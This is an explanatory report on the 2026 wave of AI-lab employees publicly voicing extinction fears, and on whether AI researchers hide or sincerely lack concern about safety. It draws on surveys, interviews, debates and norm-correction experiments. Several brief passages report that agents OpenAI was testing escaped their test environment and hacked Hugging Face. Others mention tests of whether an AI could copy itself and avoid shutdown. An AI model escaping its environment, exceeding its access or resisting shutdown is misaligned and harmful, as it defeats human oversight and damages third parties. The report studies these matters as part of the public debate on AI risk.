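Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call it fake. He also said private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

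In the third of his seven posts, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear. If this is accurate, they were softening their views for the public, which is a form of preference falsification. They were not hiding their fear from colleagues, though, since Coxon heard it. Someone who worked with them would have known they were worried, while a university researcher who knew them only from interviews might not have.

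Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI began to reply that night. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected several of the posts. Their timestamps show how soon they followed Coxon's remark about executives.

| Person | Employer | Time after Coxon's post | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | 1 hour 23 minutes | Puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% |
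| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | 4 hours 38 minutes | Has no figure for extinction, but thinks humanity will need luck to avoid every bad outcome |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, previously DeepMind | 16 hours 11 minutes | Calls Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers" |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | 21 hours 20 minutes | Would give up all equity for a 1% better chance of survival |

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He also said many staff "desperately want to slow down". Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June,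 agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

Later that month, Nanda put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He was speaking in a series of video testimonials collected by the non-profit Palisade Research. Other participants said AI companies celebrated the people who built new models more than those who urged caution. Their complaint was about career incentives, and they had no trouble finding colleagues who shared their worry.

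Wang, Marks, Thomas and Turner all described concern as common among their colleagues. The October survey did not measure such second-order beliefs. A pluralistically ignorant employee should have been surprised that so many others agreed, but these four wrote as though they already knew. They could have overestimated how common concern was, since safety researchers tend to know other safety researchers, whereas a worried majority stays silent when its members underestimate how many others are worried.

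Coxon wrote that the stakes are "well-understood" at Anthropic, but that people there feel they must get to superintelligence first because nobody else will act responsibly. According to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026), he complained that OpenAI hadn't taken the stakes to heart. On his account, concerned people at Anthropic carry on because of the race, while many at OpenAI may just be less concerned, so neither group needs to have misjudged what its colleagues think.

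### How the companies responded

The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly backed the call for pacing.

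Coxon and Amodei agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. As paddo says, Amodei's agreement required no sacrifice from Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, made a similar criticism in an interview with Reuters. He thought the companies exaggerated how much this was purely a coordination problem, and said that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

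Marks attributes the companies' behavior to commercial incentives and to a belief that less responsible rivals would overtake any company that stopped. If he is right, the race would continue even if every employee knew exactly how worried the others were, because no single company expects to gain much by stopping. If Irving is right, the companies have more freedom than they admit, and the race is partly an excuse. Either way, publishing employees' private opinions would not be enough to slow the work, though it might strengthen the staff who are asking for a slowdown.

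By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had been warning about AI since 2023, urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

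If many people took Bengio's advice, concern would become less visible inside the companies. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried, and 20 of them leave. The share who are worried falls from 30% to 12.5%. A researcher who would speak up only if at least 20% of colleagues agreed could have spoken before the departures, but would now stay silent. The people who left could speak more freely and might do more good elsewhere. But their former colleagues would work among people who were less worried on average, and might in time become less worried themselves.

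### Whether it was a cascade

According to paddo, Mowshowitz called the September episode a preference cascade, in which seeing others speak up leads people to reveal views they had hidden. The timing fits a threshold model. One person spoke, a senior colleague agreed within an hour and a half, and more people followed over the next day.

But Hubinger would probably have looked much the same if he had never hidden anything. He worked on alignment for a living, and he, Wolfe, Marks, Nanda and Coxon had all signed the July letter. Others had given alarming figures in public long before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei had told the outlet a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". This also weakens Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears for the press, at least as it applies to Amodei. Several of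 the people who replied had been saying the same thing to a smaller audience for some time, although Zeteo remarked that the group seemed to have been "holding it in".

The size of the audience changed most. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing. Americans had turned against new data centres that year, so many were already angry with the industry. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had also broken out of their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. That incident may have frightened researchers as well as the public, so they could have spoken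 up in September because they were more worried, not because Coxon had made it safer to do so.

Some of the attention was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the word. He considers this normal and thinks nobody expected so large a response. Planning, like a joint letter, can get people to speak when a gap in the thresholds would otherwise stop them. But nobody has shown that Hubinger or the other employees knew beforehand.

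The evidence better supports a more modest version of the cascade. The July signatories asked for tools to slow AI down, while people replying to Coxon said outright that AI could kill everyone. The second statement is more embarrassing to make and more awkward for an employer, so it plausibly has a higher threshold. Staff who were willing to sign the letter may have needed a colleague to use the blunter words first. Even so, Zeteo's list has only nine people, including Coxon, while 867 signed the July letter by name. If a large number of employees were hiding their fear, the list should have been longer.

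Penalties may explain some of the remaining silence. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value. That fits the career incentives account. But he still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly, and Hubinger, Marks, Wang and Thomas spoke while still employed at Anthropic. Their chief executive had already signed the July letter, so they probably had less to fear than most. Their example is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who said the same at a company whose leaders disagreed.

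### How far to trust the witnesses

Several critics complained that Coxon offered no evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes Ian Krietzberg, a journalist who covers AI, as saying that Coxon wasn't exposing any non-public practice or specific wrongdoing. Coxon agreed in part, telling Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about what competition would lead to. The lack of evidence is a serious weakness in a case against a company. It matters less for a claim about what employees believe, which an employee is in a good position to know. But Coxon didn't name the executives who sounded calmer in the press, so nobody can compare their public statements with what they told him.

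A more cynical reading is that the warnings are marketing. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that this theory was "demonstrably false", because the worries go back decades and predate both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same remarks, recorded by openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

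Krueger's point shows that the companies didn't invent the worry, but they could still exploit it. What people said and gave up is better evidence that the worry is sincere. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which a publicist is unlikely to have asked him to announce. Coxon gave up his shares, which is more convincing than Thomas's offer to do so, because nobody can accept that offer. Anonymous researchers with nothing to sell have also given similar numbers. Fortune (2026), in its first report on the resignation, notes that the typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey of 2022 put the chance of extinction or something as severe from losing control of AI at 10%. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than that comparison suggests, because his covered only the next ten years and the survey question set no deadline.

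Sincere people can still be wrong about the danger. Newport, a critic of the September posts, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Lambert thinks that many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch, and that working among people with such intense beliefs distorts anyone's judgment. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he worries about attacks on infrastructure and about biological risks.

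People who have resigned over safety may also misremember, recalling their earlier doubts as stronger than they were or an ordinary reorganisation as a warning sign. Records from the time help to check their accounts. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government, according to which workers at leading AI companies had significant safety concerns. The worries of 2026 therefore already existed in 2024, but the report can't show how many people had them.

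The testimony can't show how many employees are alarmed. At a company with 5,000 employees, ten alarmed posts would appear if 20% of the staff were alarmed and 1% of those posted, or if 80% were alarmed and 0.25% of those posted. Lambert, who knows many people in the industry, believes that a "substantial group" of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's view, but he isn't sure that they are a majority.

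People who aren't worried about AI safety rarely resign over it or post about it. The UCL survey that Responsible AI UK describes reached many of them. But unworried employees of Anthropic or OpenAI had little reason to join in during September, and journalists looking for a story had little reason to call them.

Some employees who doubt the danger may have felt pressure to keep quiet. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, a junior employee at Anthropic who thinks the danger is exaggerated disagrees with the people who decide on promotions. Staff there might then overestimate how worried their colleagues are, as the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey overestimated how soon their community expected AGI. In such a company, pluralistic ignorance could hide doubt about the danger rather than fear of it.

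## The reasons researchers give for not prioritising safety, and whether arguments move them

Explanations based on pluralistic ignorance and career incentives both assume that many researchers are worried about safety but that something keeps them from saying so or acting on it. Another explanation is sincere judgment, meaning that most researchers are not worried enough to change what they work on. On this view, they have limited time and choose problems on which they expect to make progress, and most have not thought safety was one of them.

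This explains several facts that the other two explanations don't easily account for. Researchers who talk privately to an interviewer give specific reasons for not prioritising safety. Sceptics who spend months debating the danger with people who believe in it rarely change their minds, so they weren't just reluctant to agree openly. And safety research grew fastest once researchers had language models to experiment on.

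The best evidence about how people choose their topics comes from interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 55 who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Gates was less likely to raise the question with people who had already rejected the arguments, so the share among all 97 was probably lower. Those who weren't interested said that they had other priorities and skills, that the problem wasn't theirs to address, or that they would need to see examples of it in current systems. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific research question or some incentive.

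Colleagues' disapproval is not among these common answers, which counts against pluralistic ignorance. But people often fail to notice how others influence them, as may have happened to the students in the smoke-filled room. The interviewees may also have been unusually open to the subject, since Gates says the response rate was very low and that this biased the sample towards friendly people.

### Why researchers set the subject aside

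For years the standard reason was that advanced AI was too far off. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI's panel, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 74 researchers wrote what they thought people who worried about AI had misunderstood. Grace (2017) sorted the answers into groups and thought the first three expressed much the same view: AI did well on a few showpiece problems but often failed at slight variations on them, every problem had to be very well specified, and nobody knew how to make AI general. On this view, even an AI that could live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious.

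Grace wrote that it would be shocking if she were right about the state of AI and the researchers who build it were wrong, and she tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had thought. Progress since then has badly weakened this reason for scepticism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks predictions that experts and superforecasters made in 2022. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. A researcher who set safety aside in 2016 because AI was so limited may have been sincere, but would need a different reason today.

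The related complaint that advanced AI is too ill-defined to plan for has held up better, because the 2023 forecasts depended heavily on how the question defined advanced AI.

Grace also suspected that some respondents had misread the people they disagreed with. Many researchers assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so they may think that someone who worries about AI expects it to become dangerous much sooner than that person really does. This is a mistake about what others believe, but it isn't pluralistic ignorance, because the researcher who makes it has no hidden worry.

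Other researchers have thought the danger might be real but that they couldn't yet do anything useful about it. Many of Gates's interviewees who were open to alignment research wanted concrete technical problems that suited their existing skills. Language models have since provided plenty of these, so this reason for not working on safety is now weaker in much of the field, though not all of it. Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, so a researcher could still reasonably think the hardest part of the problem is intractable.

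Some researchers object that present harms matter more. Timnit Gebru and several colleagues argued in 2023 that people who talked about hypothetical future risks were ignoring the damage companies were already doing with AI. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees said they were more concerned about misuse than misalignment, and few of the UCL respondents named existential risk as their main worry. New capabilities can't disprove a judgment about which harms deserve attention first, but they can make present harms and future risks harder to separate. For example, OpenAI's agents caused a present harm through a small loss of control when they escaped and hacked Hugging Face.

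Many researchers expect safety to come with ordinary engineering. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has compared the task to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did by building and refining them. Gates's interviewees similarly said that developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, test systems before releasing them, and not give them objectives that led to disaster. The escape of OpenAI's agents is a reason to trust such testing less. But someone who expects ordinary engineering to be enough could reply that engineers learned from early aircraft crashes too. The disagreement is then about whether people could still correct the mistake after an accident with a far more capable AI.

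Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society as electricity and the internet did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adapt to new tools. They think this leaves people time and means to stay in control. Since they separate what AI can do from how quickly people adopt it, new capabilities alone wouldn't prove them wrong. A better test is how fast companies and governments hand important decisions to AI.

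Sceptical forecasters can hold a similar view even if they expect very capable AI. In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were worried that it would. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90% that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than the worried group's. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

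### Who has misunderstood what

In 2023, Grace and colleagues again asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 671 respondents, about 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", 29% chose "somewhat", and 16% chose "not much" or "hardly at all".

This seems to conflict with the 70% who wanted more priority for safety research. Different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, but if both figures hold for the whole group, at least a quarter of AI authors must believe both. That is less strange given that the question didn't specify whose concerns it meant. Grace noted in 2017 that it covered both Stuart Russell's technical argument and journalists' fears of killer robots, and the 2023 report suggests that respondents may have been thinking of the general public's concerns.

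Researchers who think the public has the wrong idea could easily mislead one another about their own views. Someone who makes fun of Terminator stories over lunch may seem to a worried colleague to be dismissing the whole subject, although both may want more safety research. The 55% is therefore weak evidence that researchers reject the concern, and it suggests one way they could come to underestimate their colleagues' concern.

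### Unfamiliarity and doubt

Severin Field examined researchers' reasons more closely in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About 10% of those he emailed took part. They rated statements based on the main objections in 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, which Field extracted with an AI model. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

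| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
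| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that these risks are overstated. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and keeps hearing others put it at 20% could hold both opinions. Respondents who thought the risks were overstated were also more likely to see future AIs as tools and to trust that they could be switched off. Because these objections tended to go together, they look more like a consistent view of what AI is than a collection of excuses, which suggests that respondents held them sincerely.

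Field then asked about terms from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but more had.) Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, was known well or fairly well by 23%, while 58% had at most heard of it. Almost half knew the alignment problem at least fairly well.

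People who knew AI safety terms were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, and some of them are safety researchers who read about it for work. Suppose 26 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight and four of them trusted the off switch, which gives Field's 15%. If eight of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those eight trusted it, then four of the other 18 did, or 22%. The difference from the unfamiliar group would shrink from 26 points to 19. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly linked to thinking the risks overstated.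 The correlation was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than the others, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that concern comes from not knowing enough about machine learning. Neither correlation establishes causation.

Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of Field's respondents thought that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, though most barely knew the name for the theory that predicts them. In the 2022 interviews, Gates presented researchers with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called this argument valid, and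 30 of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment. Researchers who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument. The count is generous because it includes people who called the argument invalid at another point, but it suggests that unfamiliarity with the literature isn't the main difference between sceptics and the rest.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project are better evidence against Field's reading. They typically spent 80 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well, but still didn't believe them. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters and only two were experts in a relevant field, so they show that informed scepticism is possible but not how common it is in machine learning.

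### What happens when people hear the arguments

If people were sceptical because they didn't know the arguments, teaching them the arguments should make them less sceptical. Field and Gates both looked for this effect among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project followed up on the tournament.

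| Study | People | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 87 who got past the reading | Read one short passage | Slightly more concern, but not a statistically significant change |
| Gates | 97 AI researchers | Had one conversation | Months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% had done something new at work |
| Harvard event | 89 who answered before and after | Attended for about an hour | Average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
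| Karger and colleagues | 169 experts and superforecasters | Debated for four months | Neither side materially moved the other |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 22 sceptical or worried participants | Debated for eight weeks | Sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, worried group's fell from 25% to 20% |

Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings, including a piece by Russell and part of a dramatic essay about the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants reacted similarly to all four. With only about 22 people per text, Field could have missed a modest effect, and reading one text for a few minutes is very different from knowing the literature.

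How researchers respond may also depend on which text they read. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a 2022 pilot study, about 28 conference authors rated eight introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers and gave low ratings to two well-known arguments for existential risk. They often criticised the readings as philosophical or speculative and asked for empirical evidence. The study didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed, and the higher-rated pieces may have appealed partly because they made milder claims.

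Participants in the tournament had far more time, and the organisers paid them for persuasive arguments, but their views hardly moved. Karger and colleagues point out that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, as people may do when nobody will find out for decades who is right. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, blamed the format because replies often took more than a week and team-mates were mostly anonymous usernames. But the two sides hardly moved in the follow-up project either, and that included video calls. The worried group's estimates fell a little, and three of the six people who lowered theirs credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4, not anything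 the sceptics said.

The tournament also produced some evidence on second-order beliefs. Strong believers in AI risk overestimated the other participants' long-range forecasts of it, whereas pluralistic ignorance would have led them to underestimate those forecasts. This result may not apply to an ordinary computer science department, since everyone in the tournament had volunteered to discuss existential risk and 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup.

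When Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard, newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. That fits Field's idea that people become more concerned as they learn the arguments. But the newcomers had arrived about as worried as everyone else, so not knowing the arguments had not made them sceptical. By the end they were more worried than the people who knew the subject well, which could mean that the talk persuaded them or that they hadn't yet heard the best replies to it.

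The Harvard result is weak evidence about machine learning researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, the audience had chosen to hear about extinction, and Soares is a co-author of the study. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

Gates's interviews seem to have had more effect on AI researchers than Field's texts did. Besides the lasting effects in the table, nine of the 30 people who said that AGI would never happen also gave an estimate of when it might. In a conversation, someone can answer a researcher's particular objection, which a text can't do. But Gates relied on people's own reports and had no comparison group, and "a lasting effect on my beliefs" could mean anything from a new worry to firmer doubts. The 15% who took some new action are stronger evidence of an effect,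 although they might have acted anyway as AI improved.

Demonstrations might persuade people whom arguments don't. In the 2023 project, sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would change their forecasts if AI systems showed dangerous abilities in practice. One of the most informative questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, though the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The agents that escaped OpenAI's tests in 2026 came fairly close to such a demonstration, so a sceptic who meant what they said in 2023 should now be somewhat more worried.

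Researchers who think the risk is low aren't always indifferent to it. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Researchers who think like this could sincerely reject the alarming forecasts and still want more safety research.

### Opinions that nobody has examined

About three quarters of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Many researchers in 2022 had therefore never weighed the main argument for existential risk, so their lack of interest, though sincere, was hardly a judgment on it.

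Researchers have to ignore most topics to get anything done, so they rely on others to tell them what deserves attention. Many of Gates's interviewees assumed that governments, AI companies or society in general would keep things under control. If they were wrong, they overestimated what others were doing about the problem. This is the opposite error from pluralistic ignorance, in which people underestimate how much others care.

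A belief that colleagues don't take the subject seriously could also keep researchers from reading about it. Suppose that half of all researchers would become concerned if they considered the argument fairly, roughly the share of Gates's interviewees new to alignment who called it valid. In a field of 100 people who all think that hardly anyone takes the argument seriously, perhaps 20 would read about it, and ten would become concerned. A survey would then show that 10% were concerned, and no perception gap if everyone guessed that figure. Yet 50 would have become concerned if all 100 had believed that their colleagues took the argument seriously, and had read about it as a result.

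The 2023 project offers some evidence that peers' opinions matter this much. One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because people take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new information, though they may also want to agree with their friends.

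But no study has shown that researchers didn't read about safety because of what they thought their colleagues believed. They may have been busy, or have stopped after one speculative essay. The NLP survey also makes it unlikely that researchers thought almost none of their colleagues took the risk seriously, since respondents in 2022 guessed that more than a third found an AI catastrophe plausible. A researcher who believed that had little reason to think the subject unworthy of attention, but could still decide that other people should work on it.

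## Experiments that corrected misperceived norms, and what they imply for AI researchers

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI researchers act differently once they learn what their colleagues think. Psychologists and economists have run similar tests on other groups, including students, husbands in Riyadh and American adults. They tell some people the true distribution of views or behaviour in their group, then compare what those people do with what the others do. This method, called norm correction, has changed behaviour in several careful experiments and done very little in many others, so its likely effect on AI researchers depends on which cases they resemble.

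### Corrections that changed behaviour

The strongest result comes from Saudi Arabia, where few married women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh in October 2017, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. Each man said anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others would agree. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. 87% of the men agreed, but the average guess was 63%.

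A random half of the men then saw a chart of their own session's answers. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among those who had seen the chart, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who had not. Three to five months later, the survey company phoned the men again and got usable answers from 381.

| What husbands reported | Had not seen the chart (190 men) | Had seen the chart (191 men) |
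|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 11 | 31 |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 2 | 11 |
| Wife was working outside the home | 14 | 18 |

The differences in applications and interviews are too large to put down to chance, but the difference in employment could be due to chance. The new beliefs also lasted, as men who had seen the chart later guessed that 57% of their neighbours supported women's work, while the others guessed 44%.

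The follow-up relies on what husbands said, and a man who remembered that his neighbours approved may have been readier to mention an application. A second experiment avoids this problem. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a random group of them that 82% of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall job by 15 percentage points, from 18%. According to the company's records, the share who turned up for it rose by 11 points, from 15%.

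Agreeing that women "should be allowed to" work is a fairly weak form of support. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, mostly replicated the underestimation of that support with the same questions, but it found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family. The AI survey question about giving safety research more priority is similarly mild, and researchers might misjudge their colleagues on that question without misjudging them on harder ones.

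Schroeder and Prentice ran a smaller experiment on drinking at Princeton, with 452 new students. The students met in their residential groups, watched a seven-minute video of campus social scenes, and then talked for twenty minutes. Some groups heard that students overestimate one another's comfort with drinking, and discussed how that mistake might arise and how it affects campus life. The other groups discussed how to make responsible personal decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, 143 students answered questions about their drinking. Those who had discussed the misperception reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, and the others reported 5.05.

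That is a large difference for one short conversation, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was 0.05, at the usual limit for statistical significance. Schroeder and Prentice assigned whole residential groups to a type of discussion but analysed the students as if each were independent, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. There was also no untreated group, because university officials objected to leaving any students without a discussion, so the difference could, in principle, have arisen because the talk about personal decisions made students drink more.

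*Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from April 2021 in which 6,000 American adults each divided $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions. The researchers carried out the choices of a few participants picked at random, so any choice could involve real money. Before choosing, one group learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming (respondents in an earlier round had guessed 51%). Another group learned that 79% think people should (the earlier guess was 61%). The first message raised the average donation by $12, or about 5%, and the second by $16, or about 6%.

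Results like this raised hopes for much larger changes. The Nation (2025) reported that experts thought correcting the false belief that climate action is unpopular could be a "game-changer" that pushes the world past a social tipping point. But Andre and colleagues measured donations within a survey that took most people about 18 minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

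### Corrections that changed little

By the early 2000s, almost half of four-year residential colleges in the United States had tried norm correction to reduce heavy drinking, with posters carrying messages such as "Most students have five or fewer drinks when they party". Henry Wechsler and colleagues at Harvard used student surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001 to compare 37 colleges that had campaigns with 61 that did not. According to The Communication Initiative's *Perception and Reality*, none of the seven measures of drinking they examined fell at the colleges with campaigns, and two, drinking in the past month and the total amount drunk, went up.

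Colleges chose whether to run a campaign, and those that did tended to have more drinking to begin with, so the comparison can't show that posters make students drink more. It does count against a large benefit, since drinking didn't fall even where students had seen the messages or the campaign had run for longer. Michael Haines, who directed a national centre for such campaigns, blamed poor execution and complained that some colleges went from a training session to "slapping some posters up". Wes Perkins, whose survey with Berkowitz had helped to document the misperception, also disputed the findings. He said Wechsler had ignored research showing that campaigns reduced high-risk drinking, according to Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Perkins' Stance on Social Norms Receives Much Media Coverage* (2003).

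A nationwide study, *Misperceiving the college drinking norm and related problems*, offers some support for the campaigners. It found less high-risk drinking at the relatively few colleges where students who had seen prevention material overestimated others' drinking by less. Most programmes may therefore have failed because they didn't change students' beliefs. But this is a correlation, and students at those colleges might have drunk less anyway.

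Randomised trials provide better evidence, but their results are discouraging. Cochrane's *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own* summarises a 2015 review by Foxcroft and colleagues of 70 trials with 44,958 students. Most trials told students how much their peers drank. After four months or more, students given this information had about 0.9 fewer drinks a week, from a baseline of 13.7, and the share who binged fell by less than three percentage points. Foxcroft and colleagues rated the evidence as low or moderate in quality, warned that the true effects might be even smaller, and concluded that they were too small to matter in practice.

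The average effect on the amount students drank in the later trials was 0.08 standard deviations. The same calculation for Schroeder and Prentice's experiment gives about 0.34. Small early experiments often overstate an effect, because a small sample produces a significant result only when the measured difference happens to be large. The treatments also differed somewhat, since Schroeder and Prentice told students how their peers felt about drinking, while students in the later trials mainly learned how much their peers drank.

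Supporters of the approach fairly objected, in *New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), that an earlier version of the review included only three studies of campus-wide marketing campaigns. That leaves the effect of those campaigns uncertain, but it doesn't undermine the review's unfavorable finding on individual feedback, which many more trials had tested.

Recent climate research has run into a different difficulty, which is that correcting people's misperceptions of what others believe may barely change what they believe themselves. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) found that people in all 11 countries it surveyed underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. This misperception is fairly easy to correct. But in the German experiment reported in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, showing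 people detailed public opinion data had "minimal and ephemeral" effects on their own beliefs.

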